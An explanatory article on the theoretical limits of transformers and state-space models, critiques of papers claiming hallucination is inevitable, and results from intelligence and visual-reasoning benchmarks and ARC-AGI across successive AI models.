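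In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that, for an input of length n, each number inside the model has on the order of log n bits, which is enough to identify any position in the input but not to encode the whole input. The proof replaces each part of the model with gates. Attention is the hardest part because it averages up to n vectors, but circuits with majority gates can add n such numbers in constant depth. The number of layers doesn't depend on the input, so the whole circuit also has constant depth.

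The result does not depend much on the exact precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) showed that transformers stay in the class even with far more precision than is practical. The limit is stricter with a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), such models fall into AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot take a majority vote over inputs of every length.

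Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes from processing all positions of a text at once, the same parallelism that makes training on huge datasets feasible. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. They add that the restriction might even help a model learn by reducing the number of candidate functions, though they have no evidence for this.

### Following five cups

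Suppose five identical cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a text lists swaps by position. The row starts as A B C D E. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E, swapping 3 and 5 gives C B E D A, and swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A. The order of the swaps matters, because reversing the order of the first two would leave cup A in position 3 instead of position 5.

With only two cups, it is enough to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a TC⁰ circuit can work out. Similar shortcuts exist for three and four cups, where the problem breaks down into a series of counts, but the five-cup problem does not break down this way. David Barrington proved in 1989 that following five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows at most in proportion to log n. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*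 (2025) uses the task as a model because any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that more natural tasks also contain the five-cup problem, such as working out a chess position from a list of moves that gives only the starting and target squares.

The conclusion that no transformer can follow five cups through every list of swaps in one pass depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most specialists believe they are, but a proof is a long way off. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

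Even if the assumption is true, transformers with more layers can handle longer lists. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. If each round needs one or two layers, 40 layers are enough for a million swaps. Widening the layers doesn't have the same effect, because a network of constant depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows with the input. The theorem therefore shows that no single transformer can handle lists of every length in one pass, but it doesn't establish an architectural limit for any particular length, because adding layers is a form of scaling.

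### What written steps add

A model can avoid the problem by writing down the new arrangement after each swap. The next pass then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. Five cups have 120 arrangements and there are 10 possible swaps, so each pass handles one of 1,200 cases, however long the list is. The number of consecutive steps grows with the list, although the network has not changed.

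Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from a given number of written steps. If t is the number of steps, a suitable transformer can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in t steps. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t² + n² steps, because each new token may attend to all the earlier ones. Combined with the later results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, this gives the following picture:

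| Steps written for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, such as following two cups |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Anything that needs a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, such as following five cups |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, such as systems of linear equations |
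| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve |

The proofs that written steps help work by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a record of every move the machine makes. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, searches for the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. Merrill and Sabharwal's version uses a slightly modified normalisation step and idealised attention, in which each token attends equally to some tokens and ignores the rest. The survey cites a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues for ordinary softmax attention with an unlimited chain of thought.

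These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that running the model would be practical. Merrill and Sabharwal give a method for deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. It uses on the order of n² written steps for an input of n tokens. A network described in 10,000 tokens would therefore need on the order of 100 million steps, far more than would fit in the 256,000-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as a real example.

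With a small change of architecture, a model can also take more steps without writing anything, by sending its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on these looped transformers. They can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of rounds, and when both methods are limited to about log n steps, looped transformers can do strictly more.

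### Whether the theorem explains a real failure

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested models on short synthetic videos in which a ball is under one of three identical cups, or a card lies face down among identical ones, and the objects are then swapped five times. All the existing models they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%. Liu and Lee also prove that following five or more identical objects in a video is as hard as any problem in NC¹, which they present as a theoretical reason why models need intermediate steps.

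However, the theorem cannot explain those scores. It does not apply to three cups, and accuracy had already fallen sharply after a single swap. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out a sequence of moves, so it wasn't limited to one forward pass. The immediate problem was perception, since the model described swaps that never happened.

Further experiments suggest that the obstacle is training. Liu and Lee trained a small model on 500 videos using only the final answers as targets, and after 60 passes through the data it did no better than guessing. They compare this to the difficulty of learning to tell odd from even, which a transformer can represent but often fails to learn from answers alone, because seeing a small part of the input doesn't help predict the result. They then took Molmo2, which had already been trained to track objects, and taught it to write down the object's coordinates every half second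 before answering. With the same architecture, its accuracy rose from near chance to 91% after three minutes of training on 300 text examples.

### Composing functions

Another group of proofs concerns questions that require chaining two facts together. For example, a prompt might list every employee's manager and every manager's office, then ask where Ana's manager works. The model has to find Ana's manager in the first list, then look up that manager's office in the second. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably once the lists are too large relative to the layer's size. The proof counts how much information attention can deliver to the position where the model must answer, so it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

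The bound applies only to problems much larger than everyday questions. An arbitrary table that assigns one of n values to each of n names takes about n log₂ n bits to store. A layer with 96 attention heads, each delivering 128 numbers of 16 bits, can pass on about 197,000 bits, enough for a table of roughly 14,000 names. The bound rules out nothing for smaller tables, and for larger ones it guarantees only some chance of error. It also covers only one layer, while real models have dozens.

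Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to deeper models. They treat each layer as one round of messages of limited size between parts of the prompt, and show that a chain of L functions is hard for a model with L layers. This again leaves open what a deeper model could do. Written steps help here too, but Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou show that repeated composition needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size.

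### Other designs

If the transformer's weakness is a lack of consecutive steps, a design that reads text in order might avoid it. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, update an internal state after every token, and one layer is enough to follow five cups. State-space models look similar but are easier to train in parallel. Their state h changes with each input x according to

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

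where A_i and B_i are matrices. Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known versions, S4 and Mamba, nevertheless stay within TC⁰, like transformers. In S4 the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba it is diagonal, so each number in the state is only multiplied by a factor of its own. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on the order. That is only an intuition for one layer, but the theorem covers any fixed number of layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) likewise carries the bound on composing functions over to a single state-space layer.

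Allowing A_i to be a full matrix that depends on the current input is a small change that removes the obstacle. The matrix can then represent a swap, and multiplying the matrices tracks the cups' positions. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer model of this kind and a one-layer recurrent network learned the task, while S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

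The modified model is about as easy to run in parallel as other state-space models, because a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs. Letting the number of consecutive steps grow with log n is enough to escape this limit, which weakens the idea that any highly parallel design must have the transformer's limits. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the modified design would work for large language models.

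### Proofs that false answers are unavoidable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, makes the much broader claim that hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, is mathematically inevitable whatever the architecture or scale.

The first argument uses diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. Suppose a program can list every model in a family as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. We can then define the correct answer to each question s_i as something other than the answer h_i gives, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question.

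This argument uses no facts about transformers. The proof defines the "correct answers" so that they contradict the models on the list, so they are not facts about the world. The proof also shows how to compute these answers, so a program that is not on the list can answer every question correctly. Mohsin and colleagues write as if the list could contain every computable model, but then it would also contain this program, which would have to contradict its own answers. The argument also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. It establishes that for any such list, there is some set of answers that no model on the list gets entirely right. It does not show that any particular model must state falsehoods.

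Their second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof contains a mistake. It assigns question number k to model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model comes up only once. The proof works if the questions are instead assigned to model 0, then to models 0 and 1, then to models 0, 1 and 2, and so on, so that every model comes up infinitely often.

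The third theorem uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Any system that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong infinitely often. This is correct and concerns a real question, but it again applies to every computable system. It also depends on requiring a yes or no answer. A system that ran the program for an hour, then answered "yes" if it had stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, would never be wrong.

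Adam Kalai and colleagues made a different, statistical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it has not seen. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a model trained purely to predict text should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The argument is based on what the data contain and what training rewards, so it would apply to other architectures as well. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can learn to abstain.

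Most tests discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Subtracting three points for each error would make guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Mohsin and colleagues repeat the criticism of such tests but propose a scoring rule that doesn't work. It gives an abstention 1 − λ(1 − p) points, where p is the model's confidence and λ is a penalty between 0 and 1. Answering earns p points on average, so for any λ below 1, a model that is not completely certain scores more on average by abstaining.

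### Five limits claimed for scaling

Hallucination is one of five limits that Mohsin and colleagues say scaling cannot overcome. The other arguments also concern different things:

| Claimed limit | Main argument | What the argument concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Some questions defeat every program, and arbitrary facts cannot be inferred | Any computable system, or any finite learner |
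| Context compression | Models make poor use of distant parts of a long text | Training data, the encoding of positions, and softmax attention |
| Reasoning degradation | Training rewards likely text and correct answers, not valid steps | The training objective |
| Retrieval fragility | Search results are noisy and compete for limited space | The system around the model |
| Multimodal misalignment | Language dominates training on text and images together | The way of training |

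For finite learners, the paper gives a formula for the number of examples needed to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε. This number grows with m/ε², but the proof treats a sufficient number of examples as a necessary one. If the data are free of errors, a learner with enough storage needs to see each fact only once. About 18 million random examples would then include all of a million facts with 99% probability, while the formula, ignoring its unspecified constant, gives 1.8 billion for an error rate of 10%. The result holds only in the simpler sense that no learner, human or machine, can work out a random fact it has never encountered.

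The section on long contexts comes closest to showing a limit of the transformer itself. One result is that a model learns little about connections that rarely occur in training, which more long texts could address. The paper's evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with a window of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of token pairs in one large dataset were more than half a window apart, but the figure would be only 25% even if every text filled the window. Another result is that the original transformer's wave-like position signals fade with distance, which is a property of that encoding and not of transformers in general.

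The third result does concern softmax attention, the weighting formula in almost all current transformers. If one relevant token's attention score leads the others by a fixed amount, its share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the text grows. For example, if it scores 10 and every other token scores zero, it receives 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. But the lead needed to prevent this grows only with the logarithm of the length, and a score of 14 would raise the share among a million tokens to 55%. This makes it harder for models to focus on one token in very long contexts, but it does not set a maximum length.

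Mohsin and colleagues argue that a model rewarded only for its final answer can earn that reward without making its written steps valid, or even using them. This is not an impossibility theorem, and the remedy they suggest, rewarding steps that a checker can verify, is a form of optimisation. They argue similarly that the visual part of a model adapts too little if language dominates the learning signal, a problem that a different mix of training might correct.

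Adding a document to a collection never removes information from it, so their claim that information about the answer declines as a system retrieves more documents can't be literally true. The loss has to come from limited space or from how the model uses what it receives, and both depend on the particular system.

### From unlimited inputs to real tasks

Almost all of these results concern inputs that can grow without limit, or errors that may occur on only a few inputs. Real models have finite context windows, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that their bound does not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems when the input is short. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou reply that in complexity theory the difficulties often begin at quite small sizes, but they describe their own results as "mere warnings". The theorems can't determine the input size at which the difficulties begin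 for a given model. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

Some limits hold for models of any size. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves that if a system's reasoning receives identical information about two situations, no amount of further reasoning can tell them apart. When the two situations call for opposite answers and are equally common, accuracy on them cannot exceed 50%. The theorem would rule out any benefit from longer reasoning on the visual tests described earlier only if the model lost the relevant detail before it started to reason. It applies to any system, including a person looking at a blurred photograph.

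The proofs also do not by themselves show a gap between machines and people. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, so a judgement made in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. Someone who follows five cups for a minute updates their memory after each swap, so the task takes longer when there are more swaps. Liu and Lee suggest that eye movements play a similar role to a written chain of thought. The fair comparison is therefore with a transformer that can write out intermediate steps, to which the theorem about a single pass does not apply.

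## Intelligence tests given to successive models

Proofs don't show how well models do on real tasks, but researchers can give successive models the same tests and see which weaknesses shrink. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, using tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for adults. They conclude that scaling and optimisation alone "may be insufficient" to overcome architectural limits and produce balanced, human-like general intelligence. The results support that conclusion only if they show weaknesses that persist across generations and tie those weaknesses to the architecture.

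### Scores on a human intelligence test

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fourth edition (WAIS-IV), is a set of short tests that a psychologist gives face to face. The verbal comprehension tests include defining words and explaining how two things are alike. In the working memory tests, people repeat strings of digits and do mental arithmetic. In the perceptual reasoning tests, they complete visual patterns, choose pieces that form a shape, balance scales loaded with coloured shapes and find what is missing from a picture.

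The first part of the work uses scores from *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024). The team turned the test items into prompts, and clinical psychologists marked the answers against norms for people aged 25 to 29. The team left out tasks done by hand, such as copying symbols under a time limit, so the models have no score for processing speed and no overall IQ.

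The average score on this scale is 100, and the standard deviation is 15. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension (99.9th percentile) but 81 on perceptual reasoning (10th percentile). Five other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 50 and 58 on perceptual reasoning, below the 1st percentile, although their working memory scores ranged from 139 to 150.

The memory scores are less impressive than they look. A person hears the digits once and must remember them, whereas a model still has them in its context window when it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such access to the full text gave the models an advantage. On the AGI score, by contrast, GPT-4 earned only two of the ten points for working memory, where the category also covers images and sound. Part of the gap between the memory and vision scores therefore comes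 from how the researchers converted the test.

All of these models are long out of date, and even at the time, visual scores could change quickly from one model to the next. Claude 3 Opus scored at the 0.1th percentile for completing patterns and balancing scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, reached the 25th percentile for patterns and the 50th for scales, though it did no better than its predecessor at noticing missing parts.

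The 2024 results also include an uneven ability that evened out in larger models. Gemini Nano, which Google made small enough to run on a device, could repeat nine digits in order but only three in reverse. The two larger text models of the same generation could repeat eight in reverse. Google hasn't disclosed their sizes, and the models may have differed in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

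### The AIQ Benchmark

Many scores on the human test were at its ceiling or its floor, which makes further progress hard to measure. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, with nine subtests and 428 multiple-choice items. Some are far harder than anything in the original. The memory tests, for example, use sequences of up to 1,600 numbers or letters, compared with nine at most in the human version. Six Gemini models gave these percentages of correct answers:

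| Subtest (number of items) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (184) | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in words (39) | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Matching a number sequence (18) | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing numbers (18) | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
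| Sorting numbers (18) | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers and letters (18) | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Completing visual patterns (45) | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures (39) | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Finding the missing part (49) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and describe a similarly uneven pattern in visual reasoning.

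### The same algebra in words and in pictures

Much of the argument rests on the two algebra subtests, which use the same mathematics but present it differently, one describing balanced scales in words and the other showing them in drawings. In one hard item from the verbal version, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The model has to find what balances five rectangles. With four unknown weights and three equations, only the proportions between the weights are fixed. If a heart weighs 8, the rectangle must weigh 11, the triangle 13 and the square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, the same as two hearts and three triangles, which is the correct option.

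Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that this reasoning matured much faster in words than in pictures, and they call the difference the most telling evidence of an architectural bias towards language. The gap was large for the older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 24 of the 39 problems in words and 11 in pictures, where guessing among five options would give about eight. But the gap shrank to eight problems for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one for 3.0 Flash and none for 3.1 Pro, which solved 38 in both versions. From the first model to the last, accuracy rose more in pictures (67 percentage points) than in words (51).

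Scores on the picture version therefore started lower and caught up, as one would expect if training had simply covered text first. This doesn't fit an architectural limit unless Google removed the limit by changing the design between models, which outsiders can't check. Both scores are also so close to 100% that these 39 problems may be too easy to show a remaining gap.

Even a lasting gap would not have shown that the architecture was the cause. If a model can solve a problem in words but not in a drawing, it can probably do the algebra but has trouble with the drawing. The cause could be the design of its visual system, a lack of similar drawings in its training data, or too little reward for reading them accurately. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues themselves name insufficient visual training data as an alternative explanation.

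### The missing-part test

The test in which a model has to say what is missing from a picture gives better evidence of uneven progress. The researchers generated drawings and realistic scenes with an image model, then removed something essential, such as a person's nose or the straps of a backpack. The six Gemini models found the missing part in 26, 27, 26, 31, 34 and 39 of the 49 pictures. The paper's abstract calls this area "largely stagnant", which fits the first three models, but scores rose with each of the last three.

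Progress on the tests of missing parts and visual patterns was still much slower than in algebra. Between the first and last models, the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose about 3.5-fold for missing parts and tenfold for visual patterns, compared with more than 40-fold for algebra in words and more than 80-fold for algebra in pictures. The algebra figures are imprecise because the last model made only one error on each version. So by 2026 the clearest unevenness was between different visual skills rather than between words and pictures.

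Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that finding the missing part of a picture requires an internal model of how the world works, which statistical pattern matching may not supply. They speculate that current designs lack something like the brain's hippocampus, which builds maps of the surroundings. The test doesn't examine that explanation. It has no human norms, because they calibrated the AIQ items on AI models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference. Some pictures that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong might confuse people too. The benchmark can show which skills improve fastest, but not whether a score of 80% is below the human average, so it can't by itself show that models lack human-like balance.

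*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models with human norms on ten web-based tasks inspired by the Wechsler scale for children. When prompted with an assigned age of 16, GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 standard deviations above that age group in working memory and 3.2 below it in visual reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 4.5 above in working memory, and 1.9 below in visual reasoning.

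These scores are a poor measure of ability, although they resemble the old WAIS-IV profile. Shen and colleagues tested whether AI systems can imitate children of different ages, so the prompts told the models how old to be. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 12% of the vocabulary points when playing a seven-year-old and 79% when playing a ten-year-old, though its actual vocabulary was the same. The models also had to work through a web browser. When playing a 16-year-old, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 29% of the visual patterns, compared with 80% on the AIQ version. The puzzles were different, but the role-play and the browser may also have lowered the score. Because the tasks only resemble the clinical ones, converting their scores with the clinical norms gives at best a rough comparison.

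### New generations and larger versions

To measure progress across the whole AIQ Benchmark, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b_m + u_s + v_i

where p is the probability that model m answers item i of subtest s correctly. The terms u_s and v_i allow for easy and hard subtests and items, and b_m is the advantage of model m over Gemini 1.5 Flash. Raising e to the power b_m gives an odds ratio. Dividing each ratio by the one before it, a calculation that isn't in the paper, gives the size of each step:

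| Model | Odds ratio against 1.5 Flash | Step from the model before | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro | 1.68 | 1.7 | Higher tier |
| 2.5 Flash | 5.44 | 3.2 | New generation, lower tier |
| 2.5 Pro | 10.22 | 1.9 | Higher tier |
| 3.0 Flash | 31.97 | 3.1 | New generation, lower tier |
| 3.1 Pro | 51.92 | 1.6 | Higher tier, slightly newer version |

On an item that Gemini 1.5 Flash had an even chance of getting right, Gemini 3.1 Pro would succeed about 98% of the time.

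Flash is Google's faster and cheaper tier, so Pro models are presumably larger, but Google has not disclosed their sizes. Moving up a tier multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 1.9. Moving from the Pro model of one generation to the Flash model of the next multiplied them by more than 3. If Pro models are larger, most of the progress came from something other than size.

That counts against the view that size alone drives progress, but it doesn't favour a new architecture over better training as the explanation, because Google could have changed both between generations. One known change is that the 2.5 models, unlike the 1.5 models, reason in writing before they answer, a skill developers train largely through reinforcement learning.

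The statistical model also can't test the paper's main claim, that progress is uneven. It gives each AI model a single advantage, b_m, that applies equally to all nine subtests, so it assumes even progress. A test of unevenness would need a separate term for each combination of model and subtest. Without those terms, the claim rests on the raw percentages, and most of the subtests have fewer than 50 items.

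### Changing size or training within one family

Newer models still have visual weaknesses, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the Sixth Sense test showed. They also have difficulty with charts. On Chartography, a test of specialised professional graphics in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of benchmark results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. These charts also require expert knowledge, and there is no human score for comparison, so it's hard to say how large the visual weakness is.

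*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because its questions require almost no knowledge. It contains 388 visual questions of 22 kinds, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On a 20-question version, Gemini 3 Pro did better than three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. No model got more than 21.2% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got them all right.

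Chen and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which comes closer to isolating the effect of scale than a comparison of Gemini generations:

| Version of Qwen3-VL (with written reasoning) | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 14.6% |
| 8 billion | 13.1% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% |
| 235 billion | 22.2% |

The score rises by about six points for each tenfold increase in size between 8 and 235 billion parameters. If that rate continued, the model family would need more than eleven further tenfold increases to match the adults, which is not feasible. The estimate is crude because accuracy may not rise at a steady rate, and because the largest version has a somewhat different design that uses only part of the network for each token. Still, it is good evidence that adding parameters without changing the training would not be enough.

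Training improved performance with far fewer resources. Chen and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model about three days of reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar questions, using eight processors. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, about the same as the model four times its size. Accuracy on completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45%, but accuracy on visual tracking, which includes mazes and tangled lines, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

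Chen and colleagues attribute this to a "verbalization bottleneck". A model can reason in words about a pattern that rotates by a quarter turn each time, but it can't easily describe the exact course of a winding line. They think reinforcement learning mainly lengthens verbal reasoning, so it helps least with tasks that are hard to put into words. They also think progress will probably require a design that preserves visual detail throughout.

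The evidence for that remedy is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.3% of one kind of line-tracing question correctly, while most other models scored close to zero, so at least one large model has largely learned a task that should be very hard to put into words. Similarly, in the shell-game experiment, Liu and Lee's model learned to follow a hidden ball after a little training in writing down coordinates. Chen and colleagues also tried models that answer by drawing on the picture, which should avoid the bottleneck, but the best solved only 18.3% of a related set of tasks, and none solved a single maze. Replacing words with drawings was not enough, although the scoring was different and image generators may have other weaknesses.

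### Where the visual information gets lost

In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, a link passes these to a language model, and the language model produces the answer. Researchers can look for the weak point with a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular fact from the vectors at one stage. If the probe can read the fact but the model answers wrongly, the information was present and the later stages failed to use it. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared probes at the encoder, the link and the language model's output with the model's own answers.

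In several recent studies, the main problem lies outside the encoder. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models that often failed to list the coordinates of points in a chart. Probes recovered the positions from every encoder with 100% accuracy but did less well on the language layers, which suggests that the models lose or scramble information as it passes from the encoder to those layers.

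*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar failure in six models. The researchers picked 83 cases in which one model's answers hardly responded to changes in the picture. Probes could tell the altered pictures from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, although the models' answers rarely changed. The paper describes this as a failure to route information to the output. That is plausible, but the result is weaker than the one on charts. Guessing would be right about half the time if altered and original pictures were equally common, and a probe could detect that a picture has changed even if the model lacked the detail needed to answer a question about it.

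The language model may also have the visual information but give an answer that contradicts it. If a model is shown a blue banana and asked what colour it is, the picture supports "blue", while almost everything the model has read about bananas supports "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) finds that models clearly encode what is in the picture even when they give the answer expected from language. Larger models did better. In the InternVL2 family, the answer supported by the picture outscored the expected one on 58% of colour questions for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for the 26-billion-parameter model.

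That result suggests that scaling can help with vision, at least for this kind of error. Gains on BabyVision have been slow, possibly because the two tests measure different problems. The colour questions only require the model to give more weight to something it has already registered. Following one line through a tangle takes many small visual steps, which a larger model with the same training may never have learned to perform.

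The probing studies are also relevant to Liu's theorem that no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction lost before reasoning begins. If a probe can read a detail from the encoder, the encoder has not lost it, and better training of the link or the language model might make it usable. The design could still be at fault, because the link is part of the architecture and some ways of connecting the parts may preserve more detail than others. To tell whether the fault lies in training or design, researchers would have to train the same link on much more visual data, or different links on the same data, and compare the results.

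Outside researchers can rarely examine the internals of the strongest models. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), for instance, compares the information in a model's encoder with the model's answers about the layout of a grid. It could do this only for models with public weights, so it assessed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by their answers alone. Findings about where open models lose information may not hold for closed models with different encoders and training.

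*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) sets out a method that relies on answers and written descriptions instead. The researchers take the questions a model got wrong and have it reason from a stronger model's description of the image. They then have a stronger model reason from the visual information that the weaker one perceived. The share of errors that each change corrects shows how much the model would gain from better perception or better reasoning. If better descriptions fixed most of the errors, developers would know to work on vision, but they would still have to find out whether the model needed more visual training or a different design.

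## Puzzles that models were expected to fail

Developers can prepare a model for an ordinary intelligence test by training it on thousands of similar questions. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to prevent this by making every task new. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, expected larger models to keep failing because the tasks were new. Models have since come close to full marks on all three versions, though on the third only with a harness from the model's developer.

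### Inferring a rule from a few grids

In versions 1 and 2, a task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the first input contains a blue shape of nine cells, a red one of four and a green one of two, and the output contains only the blue shape. The rule could be "keep the blue shape" or "keep the largest shape". In the second pair, the largest shape is red and only that shape remains, so the rule can't be "keep the blue shape". If the new grid has one large yellow shape and two small blue ones, the solver should delete the blue ones. Version 2 uses the same format but combines rules. A task might be to keep the largest shape and then give it the colour of the smallest, unless it touches the edge of the grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper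 on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task in version 1 and 300 seconds in version 2.

This design limits how much scaling can help. Every task is unique, so memorised answers don't help, and each provides too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks also require no specialised knowledge, only basics such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper on the second version.

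Chollet's prediction had a narrow form, about pretraining, and a broad one, about large language models as a whole. Pretraining is the first round of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The foundation's paper explains that a language model that answers without reasoning first can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data, so it fails on new tasks, even elementary ones. Chollet made the broad prediction soon after ARC Prize was founded in 2024, when he called large language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

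### How versions 1 and 2 fell

The narrow prediction held up for five years. In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on version 1, and the winner solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods for the tests, reports that performance stayed below 20% until 2024, although language models had become far larger by then.

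Two methods raised scores that had stalled until 2024. Test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in each new task before it answers, reached 53.5% in that year's contest. The other method was written reasoning, which OpenAI trained into its models o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% on version 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

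Version 2 came out in March 2025 and lasted less than a year:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
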